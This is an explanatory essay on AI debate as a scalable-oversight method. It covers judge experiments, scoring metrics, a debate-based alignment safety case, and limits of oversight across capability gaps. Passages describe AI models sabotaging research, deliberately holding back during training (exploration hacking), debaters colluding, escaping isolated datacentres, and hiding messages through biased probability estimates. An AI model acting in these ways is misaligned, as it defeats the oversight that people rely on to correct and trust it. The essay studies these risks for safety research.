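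| Advisers argue separately | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Co-operative exchange | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Co-operation beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of questions, advisers and judge. Debate did no better than choosing between the two advisers' answers by coin toss. With the first pair of advisers, co-operation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones, and reading two separate arguments worked better than co-operation. Always trusting the stronger adviser was also slightly better than co-operation on average, but a judge could do that only if they knew which adviser was stronger.

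The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had very little influence. The advisers agreed at least 96% of the time, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Almost every wrong verdict therefore came from what Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, in which the adviser that started with the right answer gives it up. On the hardest questions, this happened with the first pair of advisers in about six in ten cases.

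The advisers' stated confidence would not have helped the judge spot wrong answers. The researchers counted high confidence as a probability of 75% and medium confidence as 50%. The published Brier scores imply that advisers usually reported high confidence whether they chose a right or a wrong answer.

Errors that the advisers share from the start are harder to notice, because no disagreement gives the judge a reason to question them. Suppose two advisers are both right on 50 of 100 questions, give the same wrong answer on 20, and disagree on the other 30, with one of them right each time. At the average rates in the table, co-operation would bring the total to about 69 right answers and debate to about 65. Co-operation's 13-point advantage would shrink to four points across all 100 questions.

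### What should a fair comparison measure?

In most of these experiments, a protocol does well if the judge gives more right answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this is the wrong measure, because a judge who always believed a usually honest adviser would be very accurate but provide no oversight. The result for co-operative exchange has the same weakness, since neither adviser was trying to mislead the judge.

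They also object to using either kind of consultancy as a baseline. If the consultant must lie half the time, debate's advantage mostly confirms that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they often hear only the wrong one. If the consultant chooses its own answer, the result depends on how honest current models are.

Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, measures how much more an adviser earns by arguing for the truth. Let p be the probability the judge gives to the adviser's answer when that answer is true, and p′ the probability when it is false. The measure is log p − log p′, using natural logarithms. Zero means that lying pays as well as honesty, and a negative number means that it pays better. Here is an example with invented percentages, apart from the 80% and 60%, which come from the paper:

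| Protocol | Judge's belief in a truthful adviser | Judge's belief in a lying adviser | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always believe the adviser | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Consultancy | 80% | 60% | 0.29 |
| Judge ignores the adviser | 60% | 40% | 0.41 |
| Debate | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |

The consultant is persuasive when it tells the truth and nearly as persuasive when it lies. A judge who ignored it would give it more reason to be honest, because the reward would then depend only on the judge's own knowledge.

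In a small test with 100 school maths problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate did best. Consultancy did worse than both the judge alone and showing the judge one argument without letting it ask questions. This suggests that talking to the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate. The lying advisers were ordinary models instructed to lie, with no practice at it.

The choice of scale can change which protocol wins. In the invented example from the last section, harsh critiques lowered a judge's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 20% and of wrong answers from 30% to 5%. If we treat these rates as probabilities, the agent score difference on a log scale rises from log 3 (1.10) to log 4 (1.39), although the judge now rejects most right answers. For their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on the Brier score. It simplifies to 2(p − p′), where p and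 p′ are here the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and it falls from 1.2 to 0.3. The Brier version is closer to the DeepMind experiment, where Alice's reward was the judge's share of votes in her favour.

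## Could a case that an advanced AI is safe rest on debate?

Even if debate improves a judge's verdicts, a developer still has to show that a particular AI system is safe to use. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and several AI companies have promised to write them, or something similar, for their most capable systems.

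Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, described what such a case might look like if it rested mainly on debate. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and include Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors. They call the case a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

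In their scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system to do AI research, and the main worry is that the system sabotages the work, for example by faking results. One copy advises staff but cannot run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take people a week or two, and it returns a kind of research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The sketch concentrates on this second copy and makes four claims:

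1. Training has found strategies that neither debater could improve on by much.
2. When the debaters play those strategies, they give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the system, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that share of errors.

In a post about the paper, UK AISI says a reliable training reward would require debate, exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. An *exploration guarantee* is evidence that a model isn't avoiding strategies that would have earned it more reward. Continued training then has to keep the model honest while it is in use, and the institute expects this to work only where the stakes are low.

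### A good game and a model that plays it well

A developer can't test the second claim by marking the system's answers, because nobody knows the right ones. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counter-argument and asks a judge about every branch. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

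The first part needs a solution to obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, which works only for stable arguments. They have no evidence yet that the arguments in AI research are stable. If an argument is unstable, they expect the protocol to give no answer, which would make it less useful but not less safe.

The second part can fail even if every verdict is right. For example, Alice might use "better" to mean faster in one subclaim and more accurate in another. Both subclaims are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, and a judge who sees only one of them won't notice. Cross-examination penalizes this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Buhl and colleagues hope someone can combine the two methods.

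Good human input requires that people not make too many mistakes in the same direction. An AI model will predict most of their verdicts, so its predictions must also be accurate. Researchers could measure people's mistakes through trial debates in mathematics, where answers can be checked, but the results might not carry over to questions without checkable answers. Nobody knows how much systematic error would be acceptable.

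UK AISI has suggested a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. The protocol would check whether mistakes on that share could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. Suppose 60 of 100 human judgements support a conclusion and up to five of the 100 may be wrong. At least 55 would still support it, so the answer stands. If only 53 supported it, five mistakes could reverse the majority, and the protocol would report uncertainty. This seems a sensible way to limit the effect of human mistakes, but someone still has to estimate how often people are wrong.

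The first claim concerns training. A developer can see that further training adds little reward, but this may only mean that the debaters are stuck short of the best strategies. Buhl and colleagues' theoretical evidence that training can find them comes from much simpler games, and they call it weak. They think the main danger is that a model deliberately avoids some strategies, though they say this is "mostly a hunch".

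### Errors that people can still correct

A model might be honest during training and change once the company starts using it. To prevent this, the company would keep running debates on every answer and action, and retrain the model at regular intervals. Each finished paper would also have to pass several debates. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing one debate and the debates are independent, it has only a 0.03% chance of passing five. But if the judge is fooled by the same argument every time, the chance of passing all five stays at 20%.

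Even then, some errors will remain. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. If people can reverse every decision, they have 100 errors to find and correct, which may be acceptable given the work the system does. If a single wrong decision could do permanent damage, the system is unusable, because it has practically no chance of making 10,000 decisions without an error. To have a 99% chance of making no errors, it would need an error rate of about one in a million.

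Developers would also struggle to show that the error rate was so low. If a system answers about 300 test questions without an error, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. To be as confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million questions with known answers, and the system would have to get them all right.

Buhl and colleagues take their definition of low stakes from Paul Christiano. The stakes are low if ρ × k is small compared with the total that could be lost, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions made before the next retraining. If a wrong decision costs at most £100 and the company retrains after every 50 decisions, it can lose at most £5,000 before it can correct the model.

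With a perfect reward, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an ideal system, grows no faster than a constant times ρk√T. Four times as many decisions only double this limit, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. Because debate is imperfect, Buhl and colleagues add a second term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of errors that debate fails to prevent. This term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Although continued training can correct a model that has drifted, it can't correct mistakes that the judge rewards.

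For the fourth claim, they treat each of these remaining errors as if a hostile system had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. They then ask how many bad actions serious sabotage would take, and whether the system could get away with that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad, and sabotage needs 30 bad actions. A run would have ten on average, and the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million.

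A hostile system, however, would not make its errors independently. If the 1% is an average over 100 such runs, the system could behave perfectly in 99 of them and make all 1,000 errors in the remaining one. Retraining during that run wouldn't help, because debate misses these errors. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors in each run as well as a low average, and the limit seems considerably harder to prove.

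The case also depends on ordinary computer security. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A datacentre with no outside connection should be harder for a model to escape from, but a developer would need evidence that the isolation works.

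*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from established practice. Engineers in other industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have tended to use one to justify a finished system. Buhl and colleagues cover both training and use, but they start from a training method and consider hazards last. They name sabotage, malicious code and escape from the datacentre as threats but analyse only sabotage.

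They also accept that the most dangerous systems probably won't be low-stakes. One idea is to debate many possible actions before the system carries any out, but they are "far from confident" that this would be enough. More modestly, they hope that early systems, working under careful restrictions, could do some of the research needed to make later ones safe.

### Debaters that hold back or co-operate

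Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model has tried. In *exploration hacking*, a model exploits this to influence what it learns. Suppose Bob could expose a certain kind of sabotage but doesn't want people to know about it, so he mentions it in only one debate in a million. If training lasts for 100,000 debates, there is about a 90% chance that he never mentions it, in which case training never rewards him for doing so. His results level off just as they would if he had nothing left to learn.

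In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back in this way. Some of the models could resist further training, although monitoring detected these simple forms of holding back.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to get exploration guarantees. A developer could have a trusted model write many arguments and select the best. If the selected arguments received more reward than those of the model in training, that model would probably be holding back. Another test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice was already playing close to her best, her reward shouldn't fall much.

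Both tests have gaps. The trusted model may be too weak to find the strategies that matter, and if Bob is a copy of Alice, he may hold back too. Buhl and colleagues expect developers will need new methods for examining the inside of a model. But a clear advantage of their approach is that the developer only has to find out whether the model is giving up reward, not define or detect scheming.

An exploration guarantee is useful only if the reward is sound, because a model that explores thoroughly will find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Debaters in the 2026 training experiments learned to exploit their judges and showed no sign of holding back, so more exploration might have made the problem worse.

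Debate also depends on the two sides really opposing each other. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that if debaters collude, they in effect become one agent with its own goal, and debate's guarantees could fail. For example, Bob might dispute a minor detail and leave the false result unchallenged. The debaters might not need to communicate to do this, since each copy could work out what the other would do.

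The best defence against collusion is that the two debaters have opposite rewards. In any single debate, Bob gets more reward by exposing a lie that the judge will recognise, so training should end the collusion once he tries exposing one. Collusion can survive if he never tries, so it is partly an exploration problem. A developer could also make unspoken co-operation harder by using a different model for Bob, but then one debater might be much more capable than the other.

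Giving the debaters opposite rewards doesn't stop the judge, an AI model that predicts human verdicts, from taking part in deception. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge could do this. The more capable the judge has to be, the less likely the test is to show that it can't deceive in this way.

### Questions without an agreed answer

When people disagree about a question because they value different things, a judge's verdict may reflect the judge's own values more than the merits of the question. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) examined debates on questions where neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer to go by. The models tended to prefer the side that suited the judge's described character, even when it went against their own earlier opinion. They were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had originally favoured, but their arguments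 for the other side were rated higher for quality. Rewarding a model for persuasion might therefore train it in the opposite direction from rewarding it for quality.

Buhl and colleagues leave value judgements out of their scenario. This is reasonable but hard to do in practice, because research involves more than factual questions such as whether an experiment contains a bug. Deciding whether a line of research deserves a year's funding, for example, depends partly on what the company wants.

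A better reply is to turn the dispute into a question about people, as the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate does. Alice might claim that 70% of the company's researchers would choose a certain plan, and the developer could check her claim with a survey. The survey wouldn't show that the majority's choice is wise. It also works only if the researchers haven't read the debate, since otherwise Alice could make her prediction come true by persuading them.

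### A judge who is too far behind

Liu and colleagues note that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. If the debaters are far more capable than the judge, both sides may sound equally convincing or equally baffling, and the judge can only guess or rely on the tone and length of the arguments.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as this gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between a *Guard*, usually the weaker model, and a *Houdini* that tries to defeat it. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. They also rated each model's skill separately for each role in four games, and fitted lines relating that skill to general ability.

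In the debate game, two debaters argued for opposite answers before a judge over three rounds, on 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three of the datasets, models with higher general ratings were better judges but hardly any better debaters. The researchers expected the small effect on debating because debaters compete against each other.

The gap between two players' ratings at a game predicts who will win, as it did for the debaters that Khan and colleagues rated. A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini has a 9% chance of winning.

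Engels and colleagues then calculated whether a chain of supervisors would do better than direct supervision. A weak model supervises a somewhat stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger one supervises a still stronger one. For example, with invented ratings, the weakest model might have a 50% chance of successfully supervising the strongest directly. With one model halfway between them, each step might have a 76% chance of success, so both would succeed 58% of the time. With two models in between, each step would succeed 82% of the time, but all three would succeed only 56% of the time.

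The table shows the calculated chance of success when the final model's general rating is 400 points above the first supervisor's, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the weaker side has to do | Chance of success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0 |
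| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4 |

At this gap, debate succeeds less than two percentage points more often than a coin toss would. It looks far better than the other games because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random players almost never win the others. Success generally falls as the gap grows, because the supervisors must cover it in either larger steps, each more likely to fail, or more steps, any of which can fail.

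The 51.7% figure for a 400-point gap is extrapolated from the fitted lines, which may not hold for gaps that large. The tested models had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so the largest gap between any two of them was 274 points. Chatbot Arena ratings also reflect what users like, not only what a model can do.

The games left out several of the dangers described above. All the judges were AI models, and models played dishonest roles because they were instructed to, not because training had rewarded dishonesty. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters wouldn't collude. The games also left out something that might have helped the judge. The debaters exchanged speeches but never narrowed the dispute to one small step, which is how debate's inventors hoped to help an outmatched judge. The experiment gives good reason to expect that a judge's ability will matter and that failures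 will add up along a chain, but a developer can't use it to determine how large a gap in ability is safe.

Engels and colleagues also point out that small risks add up to serious ones when oversight is repeated. If each new generation of models brings a 10% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding one falls below half after seven generations.

### What developers and institutes say in 2026

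Google DeepMind is putting considerable work into debate but presents it as research. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the company's scalable oversight team (they call the field "amplified oversight") spends most of its effort on experiments with forms of debate that the company had not yet published. They say that other safety methods are already in use, including systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, but they don't say this about debate. The company's published training experiment, on competition mathematics, doesn't show that it uses debate to train its products either.

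UK AISI states in its research agenda that no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). It lists debate among the methods it wants researchers to improve. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of its Alignment Project. The project's total funding had reached £27 million, which covers alignment research in general, not just debate.

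The institute considers this safety case weak, so its interest in the case makes more sense as a way to plan research. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a member of its alignment team explains that dividing the case into assumptions lets many researchers work on them at once. Each assumption can become a theorem to prove or an experiment to run. Buhl and colleagues also suggest combining debate with other evidence, such as tests designed to elicit misbehavior from a model, so that the case doesn't depend on one method. This seems wise, although the extra evidence helps most if it wouldn't fail for the same reasons as debate.

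### What people still control

When an AI model predicts people's verdicts and people check only a sample, they can easily catch common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the model disagrees with them on 2% of verdicts, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly include at least one disagreement. If it disagrees on only one verdict in 10,000, the same sample has a 3% chance of including one, and people would have to check about 30,000 verdicts for a 95% chance. These rare disagreements may matter most, because a debater that has learned where the predictions go wrong can steer debates towards those cases.

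Sampling also works only if people form their own opinions. Shah and Farquhar report that AI-generated evidence greatly helped people check facts, but that adding the AI system's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. So an auditor should probably give a verdict before seeing the predicted one.

People can lose some control even when every verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many true arguments that could win, and may choose among them for its own purposes. For example, a research system might always present its correct results in the way that makes its continued use seem most necessary. A debate about whether the results are true would not reveal this.

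They show how this could work in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice's probability estimates need only be accurate to within a small margin. She can make them all slightly too high or slightly too low without affecting who wins. Each estimate reveals very little, but the total information she passes on can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which lets her tell the judge something unrelated to the question. Holland and colleagues propose looking for persistent errors in one direction across several rounds, but this makes more work for the judge and limits only this trick. UK AISI is studying a similar problem under the name "unexploitable search", which aims to stop a system from misusing choices that its task leaves open.

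People would still decide which questions to give the system and what it is allowed to do before anyone checks its work. The second decision largely determines whether the stakes are low. If a company gradually lets its research system run code outside the datacentre or approve its own experiments, the fourth claim can become false even if the debates remain as accurate as before.
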